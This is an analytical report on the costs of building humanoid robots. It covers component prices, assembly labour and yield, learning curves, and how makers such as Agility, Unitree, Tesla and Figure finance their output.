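Holding a 5 kg box half a metre from the shoulder takes about 25 newton-metres of torque, ignoring the weight of the arm. The motor must supply 0.25 newton-metres through a 100:1 gear, or 2.5 through a 10:1 gear. In the same motor, ten times the torque would take ten times the current and produce a hundred times the heat. A larger motor needs less current for the same torque and so produces less heat, but the heat may still be a problem. Efficient gears do not help while the arm is still, because the arm does no mechanical work and all the electricity becomes heat.

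Knuhtsen and colleagues report that early versions of Unitree's G1 could hold 2 kg at arm's length for only a few seconds. With bent arms, they could hold 2 to 3 kg for two or three minutes, but then needed about half an hour to cool. Unitree has since improved the motors and added cooling around the pelvis. The G1 can now carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes, or hold it at arm's length for about a minute.

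On similar tasks, the robot with the cheaper joints has to stop and cool for 5 to 10 minutes at a time, which limits utilisation to between half and two-thirds. Suppose a factory has 4,000 hours of such work a year for a robot that otherwise keeps up with a person. If the robot spends a third of that time cooling, the factory loses about $41,000 worth of work a year at the $30.50 wage, enough to pay for many strain-wave gears. If the loads are light enough for the motors to stay cool, the factory loses nothing by choosing the cheaper joints.

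Low-ratio gears also let an outside push turn the joint backwards, which softens the impact when a foot hits the floor and lets software estimate the force from the motor current. Friction in a high-ratio gear makes much of that push hard to detect from the current, so the maker often has to buy a force sensor. Humanoid.guide calls the sensor "the $1,000 sense" and the motor-current estimate "the $0 sense". It also reports that force sensors have fallen in price faster than any other humanoid component, so this saving may not last.

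Many humanoids use both designs, with quasi-direct drive in the legs and strain-wave gears in the arms. Cycloidal gears, which use lobed discs, are another option. McKinsey considers them easier to produce in volume than strain-wave gears, but their weight has kept them out of most humanoids. Roland Berger expects them to mature in one to three years.

### Estimates for Tesla's Optimus

Tesla does not publish a parts list for Optimus, so the available figures are outside estimates. The best-known breakdown covers the second-generation robot, Gen 2. It circulates mostly in reposts, which attribute it to the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

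| Part of the robot | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | $21,300 | 38% |
| Arms | $16,300 | 29% |
| Hands | $9,500 | 17% |
| Torso and battery | $8,600 | 15% |
| Total | $55,700 | 100% |

The legs are the most expensive part, probably because they have to carry the whole robot and its load. A factory with flat floors could use robots on wheels instead. If a wheeled base cost $5,000 (an invented figure), replacing the legs with one would reduce the total by 29%.

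Where the parts come from can change the total more than any design choice. A later Morgan Stanley estimate, from December 2025, put the materials for Optimus Gen 2 at about $46,000 with China's supply chain and $131,000 without it, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Robotics*. These two figures for a single design span most of McKinsey's range. The second is about 2.8 times the first, which is consistent with Roland Berger's finding that trade restrictions make critical components two to three times as expensive.

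Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* estimates that the newer Optimus V3 costs more than $60,000 to manufacture in the second half of 2026. That figure probably includes assembly, so it is not directly comparable with the Gen 2 estimates. The redesigned hands account for nearly 20% of the bill of materials. If most of the $60,000 is parts, a pair of hands costs roughly $10,000 to $12,000.

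Analysts get these totals by identifying components and estimating what suppliers charge. Their estimates can be wrong if Tesla gets a private discount or makes a part itself. But even the lowest is more than twice the $20,000 target.

### How abilities add to the cost

Roland Berger's forecast for 2035 compares the costs of an entry-level humanoid for simple tasks and an advanced one for complex industrial work. The costs are based on much higher production volumes than today's, so the differences between the two robots are more useful than the totals.

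| | Entry-level | Advanced | Advanced ÷ entry-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 120–140 cm | 165–180 cm | about 1.3 |
| Weight | 30–40 kg | 65–80 kg | about 2.1 |
| Actuators | $1,265 | $4,000 | 3.2 |
| Hands | $333 | $1,400 | 4.2 |
| All other parts | about $2,300 | about $5,600 | 2.4 |
| All parts | $3,900 | $11,000 | 2.8 |

Size explains much of the difference. If the cost of parts rose in proportion to weight, the advanced robot's parts would cost about $8,100. The other $2,900 presumably pays for greater strength, dexterity and intelligence.

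Payload, the weight a robot can carry, affects nearly every joint. Holding 15 kg instead of 5 kg at half a metre triples the load's torque on the shoulder, from about 25 to 74 newton-metres. A stronger elbow is usually heavier, so the shoulder needs more torque still, and the legs have to support all the weight. Heavy loads also favour strain-wave gears and roller screws, which are expensive and hard to obtain in quantity.

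A dexterous hand needs many small motors. One motor can close several fingers together, but independent movements need more motors or a more complicated mechanism. The best motors for fingers have windings without an iron core, and only a handful of companies can supply them, according to Humanoid.guide. Touch sensors add to the cost, and Roland Berger estimates that a hand needs more than 100 of them to match human touch. These sensors still come mostly from start-ups and research companies and have no common standard.

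In 2026, a price war in China cut the cost of robot hands in half by July, although high-precision parts were an exception (Liao, 2026, *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*). Halving the cost of the $9,500 hands in the Gen 2 estimate would reduce the total bill of materials by only about 9%.

The effect on upkeep could be larger, because hands wear out quickly. A robot that works for five years would need at least four replacement pairs, which would cost $38,000 at the old price and $19,000 at the new one. The saving depends on the cheaper hands lasting as long as the old ones.

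Force sensing matters for work such as inserting a connector, where the robot has to notice that a part has jammed. A precise arm with strain-wave gears usually needs separate sensors to detect this, so the maker pays extra both for the gears and for sensors to make up for the gears' stiffness.

Battery weight limits a humanoid's running time more than the price of cells does. Current humanoids run for two to eight hours on a charge, and the target for 2028 is 16 hours, according to Roland Berger. A robot that draws 500 watts on average would need 8 kilowatt-hours to run for 16 hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh 40 kg, more than half the weight of a 70 kg robot. Stronger legs could carry it, but they would cost more and use more power. Frequent charging allows a smaller battery, though Roland Berger warns that even 30- to 60-minute charges shorten the battery's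 lifespan.

A comparison of two humanoids' parts costs has to account for what each robot can do. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a G1 contains $8,976 of parts, less than a sixth of the $55,700 estimate for Optimus Gen 2. Some of the difference comes from cheaper sourcing, but the G1 is also smaller and can carry less. A factory that needs to move 15 kg boxes cannot get the same saving just by choosing the G1.

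### Parts with and without large suppliers

A part is easier to buy cheaply if another industry already uses it in large numbers. The table summarises McKinsey's assessment of the main components.

| Component | Existing market | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, power electronics, standard bearings | Electric vehicles and industrial machines | Adapting and certifying them for humanoids |
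| Battery cells | Electric vehicles and electronics | Fitting enough energy into a small body |
| Cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) | Cars and electronics | Equipment from self-driving cars is often bulky or power-hungry |
| Encoders and motion sensors | Electronics, industry and aerospace | Only some versions are fast and stable enough for balance |
| Processors | Computing and cars | No standard, safety-certified humanoid controller |
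| Strain-wave gears | Industrial robots | Few suppliers, which need time to add capacity |
| Planetary roller screws | Specialised industrial machines | Few suppliers, long lead times and few substitutes |
| Force and touch sensors | Small robotics markets | Slow calibration for force sensors, no common design for touch |

Structural parts also have a strong supply base, because carmakers' suppliers already cast and machine light metal parts. Their methods should transfer with little change, according to Humanoid.guide. Aluminium alloys and PEEK, a strong heat-resistant plastic, make up 56% of a humanoid's mass. PEEK costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastics, according to Roland Berger, so a lighter robot can still have an expensive frame.

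Actuators account for much of the cost, and their specialised suppliers are the least ready for mass production. These suppliers do not want to build large production lines without firm orders, but robot makers cannot promise large orders until their robots become cheaper. Many robot makers therefore design their own actuators. This gives them control over a critical part, but each company must pay for its own engineering and equipment.

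Outside suppliers are starting to take on some of this work. Bosch has agreed to supply components and make motors for the German robot maker Neura Robotics. Another large automotive supplier signed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months. McKinsey expects robot makers to keep control of high-performance actuators for longer than they do of batteries or structural parts, which are easier to standardise.

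Parts that already have a mass market may have less room to become cheaper. Humanoid.guide forecasts that a robot's total bill of materials will fall by 77% by 2045, while the share spent on semiconductors will rise from 5% to 24%. Spending on chips would therefore barely change, at 5.5% of the original total (24% of the remaining 23%), while the cost of everything else would fall by more than 80%.

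Rare-earth magnets are a different problem, because large manufacturers already make them but most of the supply comes from China. Powerful, compact motors depend on magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. China controls about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. Changes to its export licensing have already made supply less predictable, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus production.

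Weaker magnets would require larger motors to produce the same torque, and the extra weight would increase the load on other joints. Quasi-direct drive may increase the need for magnets, since it replaces precision gearing with a larger motor. A company outside China that designs its own motors and gears may still depend on Chinese magnets.

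## Assembly and testing by hand

A maker also has to pay people to turn the parts into a working robot. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids and 26,032 four-legged robots in 2025, mainly by hand, according to its 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing in Shanghai. At the end of 2025, all its machinery was worth 11.2 million yuan (about $1.6 million), or roughly $50 for each robot built that year.

### From actuators to a walking robot

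Assembly normally starts with the actuators. Workers or machines fit the motor, gears, encoders and electronics into a housing, then run the finished actuator on a test bench to check its torque, noise and temperature. Workers then bolt actuators and structural parts together into limbs, attach the limbs to the torso, and install the battery, computers and sensors. They run power and data cables past every joint, with enough slack for the joint to bend without pinching or stretching them.

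Technicians then calibrate the robot so that the joint angles in its software match the true ones. A one-degree error at the shoulder puts a hand 60 cm away about 1 cm out of place, which is enough to miss a connector. Technicians also align the cameras with the arms and zero the force and motion sensors. The robot usually takes its first steps hanging from a safety frame, and it carries loads only after it can stand and walk reliably. If it fails a test, technicians have to do what manufacturers call rework: find and replace the faulty part, then repeat the calibration and the test.

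Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a newsletter article based on patent data, lists precise alignment, cable routing and calibration as hard to automate. Cables are difficult for machines to handle because they bend slightly differently each time. Unitree instead attributes its reliance on hand assembly to designs and production methods that are still changing quickly. Batches have also been small. Unitree built only nine humanoids in 2023 and 545 in 2024.

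Machines do more of the work that stays the same from one robot to the next. Unitree pays outside companies to mount circuit boards, mould plastic, machine metal, wind motors and make up cables. This cost 23.5 million yuan in 2025, or 3.5% of its cost of sales. Actuators suit automation too, because each robot contains dozens of them. The Chinese company Eyou has a line that can automatically assemble, test, calibrate and inspect 100,000 joints a year, according to Yicai's *World’s First Automated Production Line for Humanoid Robot Joints Kicks Off Operation*. That is enough for about 2,300 to 3,600 full-size humanoids with 28 to 44 joints each.

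### The Foshan line: one robot every 30 minutes

The best-known attempt to speed up final assembly is a production line in Foshan, southern China, which Leju and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision opened on 29 March 2026. It has 24 assembly stages, finishes a robot every 30 minutes and can build more than 10,000 a year, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). Each robot must pass 77 inspections and 41 tests that simulate working conditions.

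The 30 minutes is the interval between finished robots. If a robot spends half an hour at each of the 24 stages, it takes 12 hours to pass through assembly, and a new one comes off the end every half-hour because 24 robots are on the line at once. The labour in each robot depends on how many people work there:

labour hours per robot = workers on the line × hours between finished robots

The labour needed per robot is unknown because published accounts of the line give no headcount. If the line finished a robot every 30 minutes with one worker at each of its 24 stages, each robot would take 12 hours of labour. With 100 workers at the same rate, it would take 50 hours.

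How much of the work machines do is also unclear. CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes opens* (2026) calls the line automated, but Shenzhen Daily's *Leju, Dongfang Precision co-launch China's first mass production line for humanoid robots* (2026) credits an efficiency gain of more than 50% to "digitizing" all 24 stages. Workers could still do a digitized stage by hand, following instructions on a screen. If the gain is in output per worker, a 50% rise would cut labour per robot by a third, but the starting point is unknown. He Fengyu reports on the news site Newsgd that the workstations and the length of the line are adjustable and that several models can share it, which would help if designs keep changing.

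To build 10,000 robots a year at one every 30 minutes, the line would have to run for 5,000 hours, or about 96 hours a week. At 40 hours a week, it would produce around 4,200 a year. Leju would also have to find buyers for 10,000 robots a year. According to Unitree's prospectus, which cites Leju's own disclosures, Leju sold 609 full-size humanoids and 301 smaller ones from 2023 to 2025, so the line could build about 11 times as many in one year as Leju sold in three.

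eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that Figure went from making one Figure 03 a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At one an hour, day and night, Figure would make 8,760 robots a year. To reach the line's stated capacity of 12,000, it would need to make one every 44 minutes without a break. The 350 robots it had delivered by April equal only about 15 days of continuous work at the hourly rate, so Figure had probably not kept up that pace for long.

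### Labour hours and their share of the cost

Evidence Engineering puts manual assembly at 40 to 60 hours per humanoid. It cites PatSnap Eureka, a patent-search tool, for this figure but does not explain who measured it or on which robots, so the figure is weak evidence.

Unitree's accounts allow a rough estimate of the labour in each humanoid. Direct labour fell from 14.0% of the company's production cost in 2023 to 12.4% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2025. The humanoids it sold in 2025 cost an average of 61,300 yuan to produce. If the 8.1% share applied to them, each would include about 5,000 yuan ($700) of direct labour. At an assumed 50 yuan an hour, that would pay for about 100 hours, including work on the motors, gearboxes and joints that Unitree makes itself.

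Labour's true share could be lower than 8.1%, because that figure also covers four-legged robots and Unitree says materials make up a larger share of a humanoid's cost. It could also be higher. Unitree paid 68.0 million yuan in 2025 for outsourced workers, who mostly do simple, repetitive assembly and testing. That is more than the 54.0 million yuan it recorded as direct labour, so some of the outsourced work must be recorded elsewhere, perhaps in overhead or in the value of unsold robots. Even if all of Unitree's factory overhead were labour, labour would make up only 18% of production cost.

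Figure could need more labour per robot. It has more than 150 networked workstations, including lines for the robot's main modules. If one person worked at each station and the factory finished one robot an hour, each robot would take about 150 hours of labour. This is only a rough estimate, because some stations may need no operator and others may need several.

The table shows what such hours would cost at an assumed $50 an hour, compared with the parts.

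| Labour per robot | Cost | Share of $20,000 in parts | Share of $30,000 | Share of $60,000 | Share of $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | $2,500 | 13% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 100 hours | $5,000 | 25% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 150 hours | $7,500 | 38% | 25% | 13% | 5% |

Hand assembly therefore accounts for little of the cost of today's expensive robots. For a robot with $60,000 of parts and 100 hours of labour, a 10% discount on the parts would save more than eliminating all the assembly work. But a Western maker that reached the industry's $20,000 target for parts would still pay $5,000 for the same 100 hours, making labour one of its larger remaining costs to cut. At the wage assumed for Unitree, those hours would cost about $700.

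### Failed tests, slow output and repairs

The wage bill doesn't account for assembly errors. Just over 80% of Figure's robots pass the final inspection, eWeek reports, so nearly one in five needs more work. Figure says yield (the share of robots that pass) and cycle time are its largest challenge in raising production.

High yield is difficult to achieve because small risks add up over many steps. Figure has 50 inspection points. If a robot had a 99% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would pass all 50 only 61% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all 50, it would need a nearly 99.6% chance of passing each one.

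The cost of a fault also depends on when it is found. A bad encoder found on the test bench needs only a small repair. In a finished robot, technicians may have to open a leg, disconnect cables, fit a new actuator and calibrate the leg again. If 20% of robots failed the final test, and each failure took 15 hours of labour at $50 an hour and $1,500 of new parts, rework would add an average of $450 to every robot built, less than a tenth of the $5,000 for assembly. If half the robots failed, it would add $1,125, and the repairs would also take up technicians and test stands that the next robots need.

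Slow assembly ties up money as well. At the end of 2025, Unitree held 159 million yuan of unfinished products, equal to nearly three months of that year's cost of sales. At a 10% yearly cost of capital, three months of financing adds about 2.5% to the cost of a robot.

Parts and unfinished robots can also lose value while in stock, particularly if a new design no longer uses them. Unitree wrote off 8.4 million yuan of stock in 2023, mainly because the stock was old. The write-offs equalled 9.6% of its cost of sales, not far below the 14.0% it spent on direct labour. By 2025 they had grown to 15.5 million yuan but had fallen to 2.3% of cost of sales, because sales had grown much faster.

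Some faults appear only after delivery. Unitree's reserve for warranty repairs was 22.1 million yuan at the end of 2025, or 1.3% of the year's revenue. The proportion was also 1.3% in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that Unitree applies a standard percentage rather than recalculating it from each year's failures. Even a reserve based on actual failures would be a poor guide to factory robots, because most of Unitree's customers use their robots for research, teaching or shows. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year has many more chances to break down, and the maker pays for repairs if the robot is leased with maintenance included.

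### When automation pays

A maker can reduce both labour and mistakes by buying machines, but most assembly machines suit only one design. The decision depends on how many robots the maker will build before it changes that design:

break-even volume = cost of the tool ÷ saving per robot

Suppose an automated cell costs $1 million and saves 10 hours of labour on each robot. At a wage of $50 an hour, it saves $500 per robot and pays for itself after 2,000 robots. At $7 an hour, roughly the wage assumed for Unitree, it saves $70 per robot and pays for itself after about 14,300. The table converts these volumes into time, assuming one cell can keep up with production.

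| Robots built per year | Time to break even at $50 an hour | Time to break even at $7 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 years | 29 years |
| 5,000 | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.4 months | 1.4 years |

If a redesign made the cell useless after 1,000 robots, the maker would have spent $1,000 per robot to save $500. People can learn a new design in days, so a company that builds a few hundred robots a year and expects to redesign them is right to keep assembling them by hand. Humanoid designs do change often. Unitree released its first full-size humanoid, the H1, in August 2023, the smaller G1 nine months later, and the R1 and H2 in July and October 2025.

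Manual assembly does not have to keep output low. Unitree has no fixed production capacity because it moves workers between products as orders change. In 2025 it built more than ten times as many humanoids as in 2024, and nearly four times as many four-legged robots, largely by hiring more outsourced workers.

Moulds for individual parts can pay off much sooner than automated assembly, so a maker can have good reason to buy them while people still put the robot together. Figure's *BotQ*, the company's account of its factory, describes parts that used to take over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine and now take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould. At an assumed $20 an hour of machine time, a week of cutting costs about $3,400, so even a $200,000 mould would pay for itself after roughly 60 parts.

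Using the same part several times in each robot also lowers the break-even point. Evidence Engineering found a Figure patent that describes a robot with 42 actuators of seven basic designs, an average of six of each. At that average, a machine that has to make 2,000 actuators of one design to pay for itself would do so after about 330 robots. The machine would also remain useful if Figure redesigned the body but kept the actuators.

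A robot that can learn new assembly work might avoid the problem, since a redesign would require new training but not a new machine. In early 2026 Unitree tested its own AI model in its factory on tasks including assembling joint motors. The test was a pilot, and people still do most of the assembly.

Unitree is now preparing to automate more of its production. It plans to spend 209 million yuan on production, testing and storage equipment for a new factory, nearly 19 times the value of its existing machinery, and expects this to reduce its need for outsourced workers. Unitree spreads the cost of machinery over ten years, so the equipment would cost about 20 million yuan a year, less than a third of what the company paid for outsourced labour in 2025. If new designs made the equipment useless after two years, it would cost about 104 million yuan a year, one and a half times that labour bill.

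## How unit cost falls as production grows

According to Sankar, Agility expects the parts for one Digit to cost about $150,000 when Digit v5 launches, $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Two effects could lower the cost this way, and forecasters often treat them as one.

### Economies of scale and learning

Economies of scale depend on how many robots a maker builds each year. Suppose a supplier spends $500,000 a year on a machine that makes one type of part. It has to recover $500 on each part if it sells 1,000 a year, but only $50 if it sells 10,000. Larger orders also earn discounts on materials and justify automation that would not pay for itself on a small batch.

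Learning depends on cumulative output, the total number of robots the maker has built. As that total grows, workers get faster and make fewer mistakes, and engineers find out which tests catch faults and which parts can be simpler.

The two effects can be told apart when annual output stops growing. The table shows unit costs for a maker that builds 1,000 robots every year. Cost at the end of the first year is set to 100, and learning is assumed to cut it by 20% each time cumulative output doubles.

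| End of year | Robots built so far | Cost with scale alone | Cost with learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 100 | 64 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 100 | 51 |

After the first year, scale brings no further savings because yearly output doesn't rise. Learning continues to reduce costs, but each further 20% saving takes twice as long as the last. If output then fell to 500 a year, the maker would lose some of its savings from scale but keep most of what it had learned, provided that its experienced staff stayed.

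Real production figures seldom make it possible to tell whether current output or cumulative output lowered the cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so their effects can't be separated. Some analysts don't try to separate them. *Starship Sails Propelled by Cost-Optimized Directed Energy* (2011), which models the cost of beam-driven spacecraft, uses a learning curve to represent economies of scale.

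### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright published a study of aircraft production in which the labour cost, or total cost, of a given design fell along a regular curve as the factory built more of them. Wright's explanation, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), was that workers gained experience with the manufacturing process and got better tools. The relationship is now known as Wright's law:

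C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point, so:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. If the first robot costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000 and the fourth $64,000. The thousandth costs about $10,800, and it takes another thousand robots to bring that down to about $8,700. Engineers sometimes call this an "80% curve" because each doubling of cumulative production reduces unit cost to 80% of its previous level.

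Definitions of cost vary among published learning curves. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) defines cost as the average over all units built so far. At a 20% learning rate, the newest unit costs about a third less than that average, so confusing the two can make a forecast badly wrong.

The usual starting assumption for manufactured goods is a learning rate of about 20%, meaning that unit cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) describes this rate as common in industry, though rates vary broadly, and assumes 25% for its own subject because producers in a new industry have more left to learn. Solar panels have also followed a rate of about 20%. The spacecraft model uses 15% for antennas and microwave sources, based on their large-scale production.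 The Model T also followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

Individual products can differ widely from these averages. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) discusses a set of estimates by Dosi and colleagues in which many costs more than halved with each doubling of cumulative production and many others rose. Other factors distorted much of that data.

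Even a close fit to Wright's law does not prove that production caused costs to fall. Costs may fall because of research elsewhere, and lower prices may then raise sales. If output is growing exponentially, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year also fits the law. This matters for humanoids because a cheaper motor developed for electric vehicles would lower the cost of a robot whether its maker had built ten or ten thousand.

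### Agility's cost targets

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 robots a year means doubling output 3.32 times. To cut the bill of materials (BOM) from $75,000 to $30,000 over that range, Agility must reduce it by 24% with each doubling of yearly output. The table shows what the BOM would be if it fell more slowly.

| Fall per doubling of yearly output | BOM at 10,000 robots a year |
|---|---|
| 24% (Agility's target) | $30,000 |
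| 20% | $36,000 |
| 15% | $44,000 |
| 10% | $53,000 |

Agility ties its targets to yearly output, so converting the 24% into a true learning rate requires the total number of robots built. Suppose Agility has built 2,000 robots by the time it reaches 1,000 a year. If it has built 16,000 by the time it reaches 10,000 a year, cumulative output has doubled three times and the learning rate is 26%. If growth is slower and it has built 64,000 by then, cumulative output has doubled five times and the rate is 17%. The target is therefore less ambitious if Agility takes longer to reach it.

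The step from $150,000 to $75,000 is harder to judge because the launch target doesn't specify a yearly output. The step implies that unit cost falls 19% with each doubling of yearly output if Agility launches at 100 robots a year, or 29% if it launches at 250. Agility may also start from a higher cost than $150,000. Its cost of goods sold in 2025 was 2.5 times its sales. Sankar infers from this that each robot cost well over the launch target to build, although the figure includes labour, overhead and deployment.

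Applying a single learning rate to the whole robot probably makes the forecast too optimistic. Battery cells, cameras and standard bearings already have huge markets, so even 10,000 humanoids would add little to their manufacturers' experience. If 60% of the $75,000 BOM consists of specialised parts that become 20% cheaper with each doubling, and the cost of the rest does not change, the BOM would be about $51,000 at 10,000 robots a year. Bulk discounts would also lower the cost of the ordinary parts, but they would have to be large to bring the total to $30,000. The fusion costing standard similarly applies learning only to items that manufacturers will build repeatedly, such as magnet modules.

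Agility may also take longer to reach 10,000 robots a year than its targets suggest. Its illustrative schedule has about 800 Digit v5 robots in operation in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If a robot lasts five years, the 25,000 in operation at the end of 2035 would all have been built since the start of 2031, at an average of 5,000 a year. On Agility's cost curve, that volume corresponds to a BOM of about $40,000. Output could be above that average by 2035, but reaching 10,000 a year would take steep growth. The factory's capacity is ahead of demand, since Agility designed it to build up to 10,000 robots a year, according to secwatch.observer's *SEC declares effective Churchill XI/Agility Robotics S-4* (2026).

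Even the $30,000 target for parts only just meets one of the break-even tests. To recover its money within two years, a factory could spend at most $50,000 on a half-speed robot, including deployment. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 to deliver and install each robot. After $30,000 for parts, about $5,000 would be left for assembly, development and profit.

Cheaper service would help the buyer almost as much as cheaper parts. Agility plans to charge $36,000 a year for software and maintenance that it can provide for about $15,000. If it charged only the lower amount, the same factory could spend $92,000 on the robot instead of $50,000. That $42,000 difference is nearly as much as the $45,000 that Agility hopes to save on each robot's parts by raising production from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, and it does not depend on volume. But Agility would give up income it needs for development.

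### Why suppliers and buyers wait for each other

Most of the savings have to come from suppliers. Agility projects capital spending of only about $8 million from 2026 to 2028, excluding the robots themselves, which is very little if it hopes to halve a $150,000 bill of materials with its own machinery. McKinsey describes the resulting deadlock, in which suppliers wait for large orders and buyers wait for lower prices.

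A supplier's caution can be sensible. Suppose a production line for gears costs $30 million and lowers the cost of each gear from $600 to $300. The supplier has to sell 100,000 gears to recover its investment. At 20 gears per robot, that is 5,000 robots, or five years of orders from a maker that builds 1,000 a year. A new robot design could make the gear obsolete long before then. If five such makers all used the same gear, the supplier would recover its investment in a year.

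McKinsey lists three conditions for investment on this scale: predictable volumes over several years, stable designs for the main subsystems, and common standards for connecting them. It finds none of them fully in place. The robots contain many incompatible gears and motors, and total volume has grown quickly but not predictably. The Rundown AI reported that Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 Chinese humanoids for the year and later raised it to 50,000. A factory sized for the first forecast would have been far too small, and one built for the new figure could prove too large if next year's forecast is wrong in the other direction.

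A robot maker can break the deadlock through vertical integration, which means making the parts itself. McKinsey considers this a rational response to a lack of suppliers. Agility has partly done this, with leg modules of its own design. But the company must then spread the whole cost over its own robots. In the gear example, a maker that bought the $30 million line and built 1,000 robots a year for three years would spend $10,000 per robot on the line to save $6,000 on gears.

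Another route is to sell first to customers who will pay today's prices. Unitree sold to universities and researchers, and used some of the same skills and parts in its four-legged robots. Suppliers can also adapt parts they already make for cars or industrial machines. But early customers may not want the same things as factories. Building a light laboratory robot, for example, gives a maker little experience with roller screws that have to carry 25 kg all day.

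Tesla can use Optimus in its own car plants, and Hyundai can do the same with Atlas, which its subsidiary Boston Dynamics makes. These carmakers can promise several years of orders when no outside customer would, but they bear the loss if the robot is worth less than it costs. In the break-even example with discounting, a half-speed robot was worth at most $95,000 to a factory. If its parts cost $150,000, a carmaker that took 1,000 of them would lose at least $55 million. A large carmaker could afford that, particularly if the robots improve as a result. But such orders mainly show that the carmaker is willing to invest, so they are weak evidence of demand.

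Agility's investors play a similar role on a smaller scale. Related parties accounted for about $1.13 million of its $1.78 million in sales in 2025, and unrelated customers for $650,100, according to 钛媒体. Schaeffler, a large supplier of car parts, both invests in Agility and uses Digit, so it has more reason than most companies to accept a robot that does not yet pay for itself.

The remaining option is for investors to cover the difference between price and cost until volume rises. They already do this at Agility, where sales in 2025 covered only 40% of the cost of goods sold, before any spending on development. But how much money investors will provide depends on market sentiment. Agility's merger with a listed shell company was supposed to raise about $620 million. It raised about $465 million before expenses, according to Turoczy (2026), *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading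 expected November 5, 2026*. Holders of about 61.5% of the shell's public shares used their right to take their money back before the merger, withdrawing $261.8 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026).

Shell-company investors often withdraw their money regardless of what they think of the business, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about Agility in particular. A group led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn still put in $201 million at $10 a share. The stock opened at $11.26 on 5 November (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*), but Finanzen.net reported that it had lost much of its value by 24 November. A lower share price makes the next funding round more expensive for existing owners.

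### Paying for the first 1,000 robots

At the launch bill of materials (BOM) of $150,000 per robot, the parts for 1,000 robots cost $150 million. The actual total will probably be lower, because some of the fall to $75,000 per robot should happen while output is still rising towards 1,000 a year. When a customer buys a Digit outright, the $200,000 price covers the parts immediately. Under robots-as-a-service (RaaS), Agility pays for the robot first and recovers the money from monthly fees.

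The table follows one leased robot, using Agility's figures as Sankar reports them.

| | Cash to or from Agility |
|---|---|
| Parts | −$150,000 |
| Delivery and installation | −$15,000 |
| Deployment fee from the customer | +$25,000 |
| Position on the first day | −$140,000 |
| Monthly fee minus cost of service | +$7,250 a month |
| Time to recover the money | 19 months |

If Agility delivered 1,000 such robots evenly over a year, the average robot would have earned fees for six months by the end of it. The company would still have spent about $97 million more on parts than it had collected in fees, before paying for assembly, research or offices. A robot's fees would cover its parts in roughly nine months if the BOM fell to $75,000, and in roughly three months if it fell to $30,000.

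Agility earns more by leasing a robot than by selling it, though it waits longer for the money. Over five years, a leased robot brings in $295,000 more than its parts, installation and service cost, compared with $160,000 for one sold outright. But the faster the leased fleet grows, the more cash Agility needs, even if every robot eventually makes a profit. The company used $99.8 million in 2025 and ended the year with $103.0 million, which its management said would not last another twelve months. The money from the merger would cover about four and a half years at the 2025 rate of cash use if Agility added no robots to its fleet, or about three years if it first spent $150 million on robots.

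Sankar proposes financing the robots with debt. Specialist lenders already finance equipment for young hardware companies, though Agility had not used any of them when it filed its accounts. If a lender advanced 80% of the BOM, Agility would need only $30 million of its own money for 1,000 robots. A three-year loan of $120,000 per robot at 12% interest would cost $3,986 a month. After loan payments and $1,250 for service, Agility would keep about $3,264 of the $8,500 monthly fee.

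Spreading the loan over five years cuts the payment to $2,669 a month, but about $57,000 would still be outstanding when the three-year contract ends, and the customer might not renew. Agility's own cost targets add to the risk, because nobody will pay $57,000 for a used Digit if a new and better one costs $30,000 in parts by then. Older robots may already be losing value quickly. Agility wrote off $2.8 million in 2025 against equipment that consists mostly of deployed robots, and Sankar suspects that earlier models were going out of use before the end of the five-year life the company assumes.

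The contracts are a further obstacle. Agility accounts for its RaaS agreements as services, so a customer owes the fee only while Agility keeps the robot working. A lender would prefer a lease, under which the customer has to pay in almost all circumstances. No other company could take over the maintenance if Agility failed.

Agility's three-year order for 1,000 Digit v5 robots shows how these risks combine. Agility has not named the customer, whose commitment depends on Agility meeting contractual milestones and delivering particular features and specifications. The customer's warrants vest in proportion to the number of robots deployed, and Agility must deduct their value from its reported sales.

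If each robot brings in about $300,000 of fees over three years, Agility would have roughly $90,000 left after paying for parts at the launch cost, installation and three years of service. That amount must also cover interest, assembly and the warrants. If parts cost $75,000 per robot, $165,000 would be left. The order therefore leaves a comfortable margin only if costs fall as planned or the customer renews, and the customer will not renew unless the robots do enough work to justify the fee.

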